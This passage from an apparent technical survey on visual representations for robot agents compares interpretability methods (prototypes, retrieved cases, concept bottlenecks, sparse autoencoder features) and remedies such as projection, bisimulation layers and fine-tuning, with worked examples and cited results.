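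Locking the door in the red room doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because the robot fetches the key under all of them. The builder has to repaint the walls and then test the robot with the door locked and unlocked. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does something similar for image classifiers, scoring how much a match depends on each of five visual traits, including hue and shape.

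### Retrieved cases

Showing the nearest stored case is a faithful explanation if the robot decides by copying that case. With a trained head, the nearest case is only an illustration, because the head may rely on directions in the representation that contribute little to the distance. In the earlier example with keys and balls, the stored case nearest to the blue key was the blue ball, worth −1. The linear head correctly valued the blue key at 1, so showing the blue ball as the explanation would have suggested the opposite prediction.

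For a linear head, the kernel formula gives an exact alternative, because the prediction is a sum with one term for each training case. In the earlier version with only the red key and the red ball as training cases, their coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, and their kernel scores with the blue key are −8 and −10. The prediction for the blue key is

0.5 × (−8) + (−0.5) × (−10) = −4 + 5 = 1.

The whole positive part comes from the red ball, which shares neither colour nor shape with the blue key. The head assigns value to the blue key because it is so unlike something bad. This explanation is faithful, but few people would find it helpful.

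An encoder can also retrieve cases that make sense to people. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) tested this on 300 situations described in text, 100 for each of three best actions. Random retrieval would therefore find a case with the same best action about a third of the time. When a language model first expanded the descriptions and a general sentence encoder embedded them, the nearest case had the same best action more than 95% of the time. Among the ten nearest cases, the figure was above 92%. A small network trained on the task for 70,000 frames did only slightly better than an untrained one.

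These matches would mislead the reader if the agent used the small network to choose its actions, because the cases would look sensible but have played no part in the decision. Similarly, an encoder that represents locks well might retrieve a locked blue door to explain why the household robot stopped at a locked red one. That explanation would be clear but wrong if the robot follows the walls.

### Prototypes

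A *prototype* is an example chosen to represent one kind of decision, such as a picture of a sharp bend for "turn left". Kenny and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, introduced PW-Net, which keeps a trained agent's encoder and replaces its last layer with a comparison to prototypes chosen by people. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the similarity score for a prototype at distance *d* as

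log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, the score is 9.2 at distance 0, 4.6 at distance 0.1 and 0.7 at distance 1. The agent multiplies these scores by weights set by hand and adds them up to get its action.

Vamshi and Yang also choose the prototypes automatically. They train a small network to group an agent's recorded states by action, then use the real state nearest to each group's learned centre as a prototype. The table compares average rewards for agents with the same encoder.

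| Agent | Car racing | Two-legged walker | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 219.6 | 312.3 | 12.1 |
| Automatic prototypes | 220.9 | 312.1 | 15.0 |
| PW-Net's own choice of prototypes | 220.7 | 308.3 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary cluster centres as prototypes | −1.6 | −105.7 | −19.5 |

The prototypes faithfully explain the new agent, because it computes its actions from them, but they may not explain the original agent. In Pong, the agent with automatic prototypes scored about 3 points more than the original, so the two can't always have made the same decisions. A builder who wants to explain the original should compare the two agents' actions state by state.

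The labels used to find prototypes can hide differences too. For the walker, each state gets the label of the joint with the strongest command, regardless of direction. One prototype may therefore have to represent both bending and straightening a knee.

Vamshi and Yang also asked people to predict whether the racing car would drive safely in 20 scenes. One group of 25 saw the prototypes, and another 25 people got no explanation. The groups gave similar ratings for ten ordinary scenes, but the group with prototypes was better at predicting failure in ten scenes with new road types and obstacles. The car failed in all ten of these scenes and in none of the ordinary ones. The prototypes may therefore have helped just by showing people what a normal road looked like, which would be enough to make them suspicious of unusual ones.

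Even when a prototype does determine the output, a person may not see the resemblance. *This looks like what?* (2025) describes a bird classifier that gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite different to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially made noise, or even JPEG compression artefacts, can make this kind of explanation misleading.

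Two other designs address parts of these problems. *This State Looks Like That* builds prototypes into the agent from the start of training, so there is no separate original agent for them to misrepresent. Each prototype has its own distribution of actions, and the agent mixes these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype. *ProtoX* explains an existing agent with prototypes that reflect both how a state looks and what kind of scenario it belongs to, since an agent may take the same action in states that look different.

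### Clusters of past attempts

An explanation can also point to the experience that taught the agent to act as it did. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this for agents trained on recordings:

1. An encoder turns each recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards into one embedding, and an algorithm groups the sequences into clusters.
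2. The researchers retrain the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out.
3. For the decision in question, they keep the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original's.
4. Among these, they pick the agent whose training data has the embedding closest to that of the full data. The cluster this agent lacked is the explanation.

Retraining without some of the data directly tests that data's influence. But the encoder determines how the data is clustered, and it can also determine which cluster a decision is attributed to.

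The results for Seaquest, a submarine game, suggest that the second effect is large. Each of the eight retrained agents, one per cluster, chose a different action from the original in 90% to 94% of cases. Step 3 therefore did little to separate them, and the choice depended mostly on the embedding distance in step 4. The closer a retrained agent's data was to the full data, the more decisions the method attributed to the cluster missing from that data (rank correlation −0.92).

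Two clusters together received 57% of the attributions, and they were the only ones whose removal raised the agent's estimated value at the start of the game. The high rate of changed actions may partly reflect instability in retraining. The researchers could check this by removing random sets of recordings of the same size and seeing whether the actions change as often.

In a separate test in a simple grid world, ten people chose the recording they thought best explained a move, and 70% of the time they chose one that the method had selected. This is evidence that the explanations are understandable, but it doesn't show that they are faithful, because people may agree with a plausible explanation that is wrong.

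In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) attribute actions to short segments of a recording, each with one recognizable behaviour, because a long recording may contain several.

### Concepts that the agent has to use

A named concept, such as "close to cyclist", is easier to understand than a list of similar cases. In September 2026, Kenny and colleagues published CW-Net, which adds named concepts to the system that plans a self-driving car's path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts. The last part of the planner has to use the predicted concepts to choose the path.

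*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test car that kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed the concept of a stopped vehicle ahead. There was no such vehicle, but the explanation correctly identified what had led the car to stop.

The same car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, because its emergency braking system intervened. CW-Net showed that the planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist, and MIT News reports that the path the planner chose would have caused a collision. An explanation of the planner alone can't identify a cause outside it, so the builder has to check which part of the system produced the action.

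### Sparse features

When an agent has no built-in concepts, researchers can look for learned ones with a *sparse autoencoder*. This network rewrites a list of numbers from inside the agent as a sum of features, with only a few of the many possible features active at a time. It learns by minimizing the error in rebuilding the list plus a penalty equal to λ times the features' total activity.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) applied this to robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the named fact was true at least 90% of the time the feature was strongly active and the name passed the same test on new recordings.

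A feature that accompanies an action doesn't necessarily cause it, so the researchers also held features at a high value and watched the robot. In the policy OpenVLA, this produced the expected movement for 12 of 14 movements, with the share of steps in the named direction rising from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another policy, π0.5, holding a feature named for movement in one direction at a high value reduced such movement from 36% of steps to 6%, so the feature did affect the action, but in the opposite way from what its name suggested.

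Ahmed and colleagues then gave a language model the record of active features and had it write a short note about each failure. For OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the model's answers about events such as grasping matched the record. But the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, because the available concepts didn't cover every stage of the task.

A feature's name is also ambiguous when two things always occur together in training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) points out that robot policies are trained with each object in roughly one place. A feature that seems to represent "reach for the soup" may represent "reach for this spot", and activating it would produce the same movement either way.

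To separate the two, they recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it during another. The robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the scene was different. But they inserted the activity close to the policy's output, so this result is partly what one would expect from replaying the actions themselves. Moving the object during normal operation is a more direct test. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time after small changes in position.

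*VisualScratchpad* applies a sparse autoencoder to a frozen CLIP encoder inside a model that answers questions about pictures. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a person with a walking frame was sitting. Features for chairs and sitting were active, and setting them to zero changed the answer to "standing". In another, a feature for gloves was active, but the model still answered that a cup in a gloved hand was on a surface. It answered correctly when the question mentioned a mitten. These are only selected examples, but they show that an active feature may or may not affect the answer.

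### Differences that embeddings cannot reveal

If a locked door and an unlocked door have the same embedding, any explanation computed only from that embedding must be the same for both. The retrieved case, the similarity scores and the active features are all identical. An explanation that calls the door locked is therefore wrong for the unlocked one. Comparing the doors with more stored cases doesn't help, because the same encoder produced those cases' embeddings.

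A sparse autoencoder can also lose information that the encoder kept. Suppose a fact contributes an amount *s* to the embedding, in a direction that no other feature uses. If the autoencoder represents it with activity *a*, its loss is

(*s* − *a*)² + λ*a*.

This is smallest at *a* = *s* − λ/2, or at *a* = 0 if *s* − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.05, a wall colour that contributes 0.30 gets an activity of 0.275, while a lock that contributes 0.02 gets an activity of 0. The lock might still affect the head's output, but no feature would represent it.

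The absence of a "locked" feature therefore doesn't show that the door is unlocked. In their notes, Ahmed and colleagues rightly treat an inactive concept as something the policy did not represent, never as a fact about the scene.

Some checks need only the agent, but others need the original images or a second encoder:

| Question | What the builder needs |
|---|---|
| Which stored cases contributed to the output? | The embeddings and the head |
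| Does a feature affect the action as its name suggests? | The running agent, with the feature held at a chosen value |
| Is the named concept true of the scene? | The original image, with a label from a person, a simulator or another sensor |
| Which visible trait made two cases match? | Copies of the image with one trait changed at a time |
| Has the encoder dropped a difference nobody thought of? | A second encoder that separates images the first one merges |

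The two encoders may both miss the same difference. A builder who already knows that a difference matters, such as whether a door is locked, should therefore photograph the same doors locked and unlocked and compare the explanations.

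## Changing what the agent treats as alike

A builder who finds that the encoder places two situations too close together or too far apart can correct this at several points between the camera and the action. Changes near the action usually take less work and are easier to undo, but the encoder limits what they can achieve. A change that works on the embedding alone can bring together situations that the encoder wrongly separates, but it can't distinguish situations that the encoder maps to the same embedding. Distinguishing those requires another input or a different encoder.

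### Leaving the embeddings alone

The mildest remedy is to train the head on more varied scenes. If the builder can't change how the training scenes look, adding random noise to the embeddings can partly substitute. Zelezetsky and colleagues found that new backgrounds mostly move embeddings along the leading principal components, so they add noise along those components during training, with more noise where the embeddings vary more. On four of five video games, this worked better under new visuals than RAD, a method that alters the training images, and it didn't hurt performance in familiar scenes. Most of the encoders were trained on the task itself, so the gain may differ for a public encoder.

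For a linear head trained on squared error, the effect of the noise is easy to calculate. If the noise along component *k* has a standard deviation of *s* times that component's own, it raises the expected error by

*s*² Σ λₖ*w*ₖ²,

where λₖ is the variance of the component and *w*ₖ the head's weight on it. This is the same as an ordinary weight penalty on whitened embeddings, so like whitening it doesn't help when wall colour and lock always agree in training.

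Noise can fix only sensitivity to nuisance variation. It makes a near-collision worse if the small difference that matters lies along a noisy direction.

### Reweighting and projecting

The builder can also change the embeddings with a fixed formula. Whitening evens out the scales of all the features, while a projection removes one direction completely. To find the direction for wall colour, the builder photographs several rooms with both colours and averages the change in the embedding. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

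φ′ = φ − (φ · *u*)*u*.

Suppose new paint always moves the embedding by 0.30 along *u*. The projection then reduces this distance to 0. The lock's distance of 0.02 stays the same only if its direction is perpendicular to *u*. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, it falls to 0.016, about the same as the camera noise of 0.015 in the earlier example. In a real encoder, the effect of paint also varies from room to room, so the projection would not remove all of it.

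A robot that also touches up paintwork needs a second arrangement. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* describes a way to switch between arrangements without changing the encoder. The similarity of two transformed embeddings *x* and *y* becomes *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where a single linear layer computes the matrix *A* from a context image. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart with no context, the model picked the dog as the odd one out. With a picture of a deer as the context, it picked the canoe, as people did.

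Using a context image raised agreement with people's choices by up to 15% over the same model without context, and the improvement held for DINOv2 and two other encoders. The experiments tested judgements about photographs, not control. For a robot, the builder could replace the context image with a description of the job.

### A trained layer on frozen features

A trained layer can remove nuisance variation that doesn't lie along one direction. JEPA-Bisim, by Toso and colleagues, adds such a layer to DINO-WM, the planner built on frozen DINOv2 features. The layer is meant to remove what they call *slow features*, such as a background that hardly changes between frames. These are easy to predict, so a world model can get a low prediction error by representing them well, even if it represents moving objects badly.

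The added layer, a small network shared by all the patches of an image, reduces each patch's 384 numbers to 32. Call the result *w*. A second network, *T*, predicts the next *w* from the recent ones and the actions, and its prediction error is one part of the training loss. The other part compares two moments from different recordings:

(‖*w* − *w*′‖ − γ‖*T*(*w*, *a*) − *T*(*w*′, *a*′)‖)².

If γ is 0.9 and the two predicted next embeddings are 0.5 apart, the current ones should be 0.45 apart. Situations with similar futures therefore move closer together. The actions *a* and *a*′ come from separate recordings, so even two copies of the same situation can have a target distance above 0.

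This is the on-policy bisimulation metric without its reward term. Toso and colleagues dropped the reward because the user chooses the goal after training, and a reward would tie the layer to one task. They also tried adding a reward predictor in the maze, but its error fell to almost zero early in training, so it offered little further signal. Dropping the reward weakens the guarantee, because the bound on how much two situations' total planning costs can differ grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of being limited by discounting.

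Dropping the reward also makes collapse, where every situation gets the same embedding, the ideal solution. The correct distances are then all 0, as when an agent has never received a reward, and the collapsed embedding also makes the prediction error 0. Only an additional term prevents collapse, so the final distances are a compromise between that term and the rest of the objective, which pushes them towards 0.

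The usual term, from a method called VICReg, requires a minimum spread in every dimension. Toso and colleagues found that this preserved information about the background. In their maze images, the first principal component of the features from DINOv2 and two related encoders, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, mostly encoded background and layout. They therefore started with the usual term, then switched to one that requires a minimum spread only from the second component onward. Embeddings of the same maze position on different backgrounds were still clearly different before the switch, but were close together after further training with the new term.

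This depends on the nuisance dominating the first component. If an encoder represented the robot's position in that component instead, the method would no longer protect the most useful feature.

The table shows success rates in PointMaze, with 50 trials per condition. For the middle version of DINO-WM, 40% of the training recordings had altered backgrounds.

| Background | DINO-WM | DINO-WM, varied training | JEPA-Bisim |
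|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Slight change | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Colour gradient | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Large colour change | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Large colour gradient | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Moving coloured dots | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average relative loss | 21.5% | 7.8% | none (3.1% gain) |

The gain of 3.1% is only about one extra success per condition, so it could easily be chance. The difference from plain DINO-WM is much larger. Varied training worked perfectly for the milder changes and less well for the larger ones, which included a gradient more extreme than any in its training data.

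JEPA-Bisim's training data included no changed backgrounds, so its loss never compared the same scene on two backgrounds. Much of its robustness may come from the smaller embedding and the treatment of the first component. A builder who copies the method could test this by comparing it with a layer of the same size trained without the bisimulation loss.

Pretrained features also mattered. With an encoder trained from scratch, the average relative loss in success was 29.4%. With SimDINOv2 it was only 3.0%, but the success rate on the unchanged maze was just 0.40, so a small relative loss doesn't mean that an agent performs well.

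The results are more mixed for PushT, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. Both models trained on only 1,000 samples, compared with 18,500 in the original DINO-WM work. When the visuals changed, DINO-WM lost an average of 47.6% of its success rate and JEPA-Bisim lost 7.8%. But on the unchanged task, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 36% of trials and DINO-WM in 48%. With 50 trials each, that gap could be chance, but it is still relevant to anyone building an agent.

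JEPA-Bisim had an average success rate of about 0.33 over the five changed conditions, compared with about 0.25 for DINO-WM. If these figures are right, JEPA-Bisim is the better choice only when more than about 60% of the scenes look different from those in training.

The layer can reduce sensitivity to nuisance variation, but it can't undo a collision in DINOv2 and can create new ones. Suppose a robot pushes blue and green blocks that slide identically. Colour doesn't affect their motion, so the loss favours removing it, and the planner may then fail when a user asks for the blue block. The goal-cost adapter described earlier is also a trained layer and has the same limit, but it corrects distances that mislead the planner about progress.

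### Adding an input

If the representation doesn't distinguish locked doors from unlocked ones, the builder can add a sensor in the door frame that directly detects whether the door is locked. The builder can also add a time encoding if the robot confuses stages of a task.

A second encoder can help when two situations look different but the first encoder gives them nearly the same embedding. If the agent joins the two embeddings end to end, their squared distances add. Suppose the first encoder puts locked and unlocked doors 0.02 apart and the second puts them 0.20 apart. In the joint embedding, the doors are √(0.0004 + 0.04) = 0.201 apart. A second encoder can't remove nuisance variation, though, because adding a squared distance never reduces the total. If the first encoder puts red and blue rooms 0.30 apart, they are at least 0.30 apart in the joint embedding.

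*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) pairs a frozen image encoder with a trainable one in robot policies built on vision-language models. If a policy has one encoder, the method copies it, freezes one copy and trains the other. If the policy already has two, the method freezes one of them. The policy's head can then use features specific to the robot's task without losing the original ones, but the agent has to run both encoders on every image.

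### The case for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so it can in principle fix both errors. The strongest evidence for it comes from *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, which changed only the image encoder in a small robot policy. The tests covered 40 simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each.

| Image encoder | Average success |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 97.0% |
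| DINOv2, frozen | 77.2% |
| Same network, trained from random weights | 78.1% |
| ResNet-34, trained from random weights | 82.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned | 74.5% |

Freezing DINOv2 removed all of its advantage over training from scratch. The gap is far too large to be chance variation between trials, but the researchers trained with only one seed.

A probe trained to predict the robot's next actions from the policy's visual features reached an R² of 0.81 with the fine-tuned encoder and 0.24 with the frozen one. Frozen DINOv2 may still capture the necessary detail, because the probe read the features after another part of the policy had compressed them, and that part may have failed to keep it. Fine-tuning also grouped the features more clearly by stage of the task, so it may reduce confusion between similar-looking frames.

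The test scenes resembled the training demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how fine-tuning affects robustness to new surroundings. In the house experiment of Srivastava and colleagues, agents on frozen DINOv2 did better after the house was repainted than agents that trained their own encoders. The two results are compatible, since an agent with a frozen encoder can be worse at precise movements in a familiar scene and still do better in an unfamiliar one.

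The size of the trainable part may matter too. *MAPS* (2025) reports that freezing the image encoder generally improved OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters. When its language network was frozen instead, OpenVLA almost never succeeded on one benchmark. The compact policy has only about 27 million parameters outside its image encoder, so it may have less capacity to make up for unsuitable features. Even for OpenVLA, *MAPS* concludes that freezing alone is not a reliable way to generalize.

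### What fine-tuning can destroy

An encoder that learns from a narrow set of robot recordings can lose distinctions that aren't needed for those recordings. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenVLA with the vision-language model it came from. In the original model, the internal features for cups, bottles and knives formed separate groups. Training on actions made those groups overlap heavily in OpenVLA.

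A test of behaviour had the robot put a carrot on whichever board showed a named symbol. The carrot was easy to grasp, so most failures should have come from choosing the wrong board. The original model only had to say where the right board was. OpenVLA did much worse than the original model on nearly every kind of symbol, especially traffic signs, arrows, public signs and weather icons. The exception was colour, which is often useful for the tasks in robot recordings. The two models had different tasks, but that can't easily explain why colour was the only exception.

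A builder can limit this loss by keeping the encoder close to a fixed reference. Kachaev and colleagues added a training term that keeps the policy's middle-layer features close to those of a frozen image model. In unfamiliar scenes, this improved success by up to 10% relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

Gong and colleagues similarly penalized each CLIP embedding for moving away from its original position while they trained CLIP's similarity scores to be closer to DINOv2's. Training took about 30 hours on two consumer graphics cards. Afterward, a linear probe on one CLIP model counted objects correctly 49.7% of the time, up from 41.3%. A language model that already used CLIP's embeddings also improved slightly without retraining, so existing heads may still work.

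Limiting how far embeddings can move also limits the repair. If no embedding moves by more than δ, the distance between two situations can grow by at most 2δ. Raising the lock's distance from 0.02 to 0.20 therefore requires a δ of at least 0.09.

When the agent learns by trial and error, fine-tuning can also be unstable. Because the head starts out untrained, the first updates to the encoder can damage useful features. Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, found that on realistic navigation tasks the best learning rate for the encoder was the smallest one they tried. At that rate the encoder hardly changed, and the agent did no better than one with a frozen encoder.

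### Freezing the lower layers

Arnold and Sha asked which parts of an encoder need to change. One of their tests was a game in which a block must jump when it is exactly 14 pixels from an obstacle. They pretrained an encoder on 70 versions of the game and transferred it to 70 others. With the encoder frozen, the agent did worse than one that learned from scratch.

The frozen embedding contained all the information the agent needed. One linear probe predicted the distance to the obstacle with a mean squared error below one pixel, and another predicted the right action every time. Fine-tuning changed how situations were arranged in the embedding. With the frozen encoder, 91.4% of a situation's five nearest neighbours had the same correct action as that situation, compared with 98.8% after fine-tuning and 83.0% with a random encoder.

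To find out which layers had to change, the researchers tested how well a linear model could predict the value of each action from each layer's output. In the early layers, the error was about the same before and after fine-tuning, so they froze those layers and trained the rest. On the navigation tasks, the agent learned faster and reached higher rewards this way than with the whole encoder either frozen or fine-tuned. However, the whole encoder must first be fine-tuned to make the comparison, and the number of layers to freeze differed from task to task. Jones and colleagues' results also favour fine-tuning only part of the encoder when the surroundings change.

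Arnold and Sha then added a loss, PiSCO, that arranges embeddings by the policy they induce. It makes two altered copies of an image and compares the action probabilities that the policy gives for each. If one copy gives a 90% chance of jumping and the other 60%, the penalty is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The embeddings themselves don't have to match. This matters at 14 and 15 pixels from the obstacle, where the images look almost the same but call for different actions. On two simulated control tasks, PiSCO worked better than losses that directly pull together the embeddings of altered copies.

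This measure is on-policy, so it is only as good as the policy. PiSCO can reduce nuisance variation. Training the upper layers can separate situations that the agent wrongly treats as alike, but only if the frozen layers still represent them differently.

Situations can also be grouped by value. In *Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations*, Lekkala, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to give similar representations to images with similar estimated values, even from different games, and then froze the encoders. On unseen games and cities, agents using these encoders earned up to twice the reward of those using earlier pretraining methods. In the locomotion tests, the best threshold for treating values as similar was 0.03. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold would merge the locked and unlocked doors, whose values would differ by only 0.01.

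### Training on people's judgements

Researchers can use people's similarity judgements to train an encoder as well as to test it, but training takes many judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* addresses this with a teacher model that imitates people's judgements. To build the teacher, the researchers fitted a linear transformation of a large image model's embeddings to an existing set of people's odd-one-out choices. The teacher matched 61.7% of people's choices in new cases, close to the estimated limit of 66.7%. The researchers then used it to label a much larger number of image triplets, and fine-tuned other encoders to match those labels.

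The new encoders also often did better on other tasks. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and data set. On a set of photographs chosen because they mislead image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The gains were largest for broad categories. DINOv2's agreement with people rose from 57.4% to 68.6% when the choices involved very different things, but only from 57.7% to about 62% for fine distinctions. The training generally moved images from the same category closer together. That helps a classifier, but it could shrink the difference between locked and unlocked doors, which the household robot needs to tell apart. A builder should measure the lock's effect on the embedding again before using such an encoder.

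Human-like categories may still be useful for explanations. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six image encoders and found that how well people could interpret an encoder's features correlated with how closely the encoder agreed with people on broad similarity. It did not correlate with agreement on fine visual detail or with performance on standard tasks.

For control, the question people answer has to be more specific. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) fine-tuned a video encoder on 24,096 choices people made when comparing 200 short videos. They were told to focus on what the people in the videos were doing. Researchers could use the same method to ask which two scenes call for the same robot action.

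*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) presents a more flexible model, which scores how alike two images are in a respect described in words. It matched people's odd-one-out choices more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 62.0% even though it was given all three images at once. Such a model could label pairs of robot scenes for training, but someone would still have to check its labels for small differences such as locks.

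An agent can also learn its representation from people's preferences. *What Matters to You?* (2023) assumes a user has both a reward and a representation of the features that reward depends on, and the robot must learn both. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to align the robot's visual representation with theirs. Learning from preferences can reveal that a user cares about a feature the builder never listed.

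### Matching the remedy to the fault

Adding a layer or retraining the encoder can change the representations of situations that the builder meant to leave alone, so the last column often lists a test for the opposite error.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy to try first | Check to rerun afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls after a repaint | Change only the paint, then retrain only the head | Varied scenes or noise in training, then a projection or trained layer | Repaint again, and lock the door to see whether the robot still notices |
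| The robot follows wall colour although a probe can read the lock | Rooms where colour and lock disagree | A new head trained on such rooms, with whitening or a weaker weight penalty | Which door it chooses in new rooms, with the colours swapped |
| Situations that need different actions have nearly the same embedding | Difference in correct action divided by embedding distance | A sensor or second encoder, then fine-tuning | The same pairs, then a repaint |
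| The robot confuses stages of a task | Compare frames from the same attempt | A time encoding or recent frames | Delay the robot halfway through |
| The planner stalls although the goal has the lowest cost | Plot the cost along a successful attempt | Nearer targets or a goal-cost adapter | The same plot in a new layout, then the success rate |
| The planner prefers a wrong result to the intended one | Compare the costs of the two results | A better goal picture or a cost that ignores irrelevant features | Search for other wrong results with a low cost |
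| Fine-tuning helps in familiar scenes but hurts in new ones | Probe for facts that the new training data rarely uses | Freeze the lower layers or hold the encoder near a frozen copy | Every earlier distance and behaviour test |
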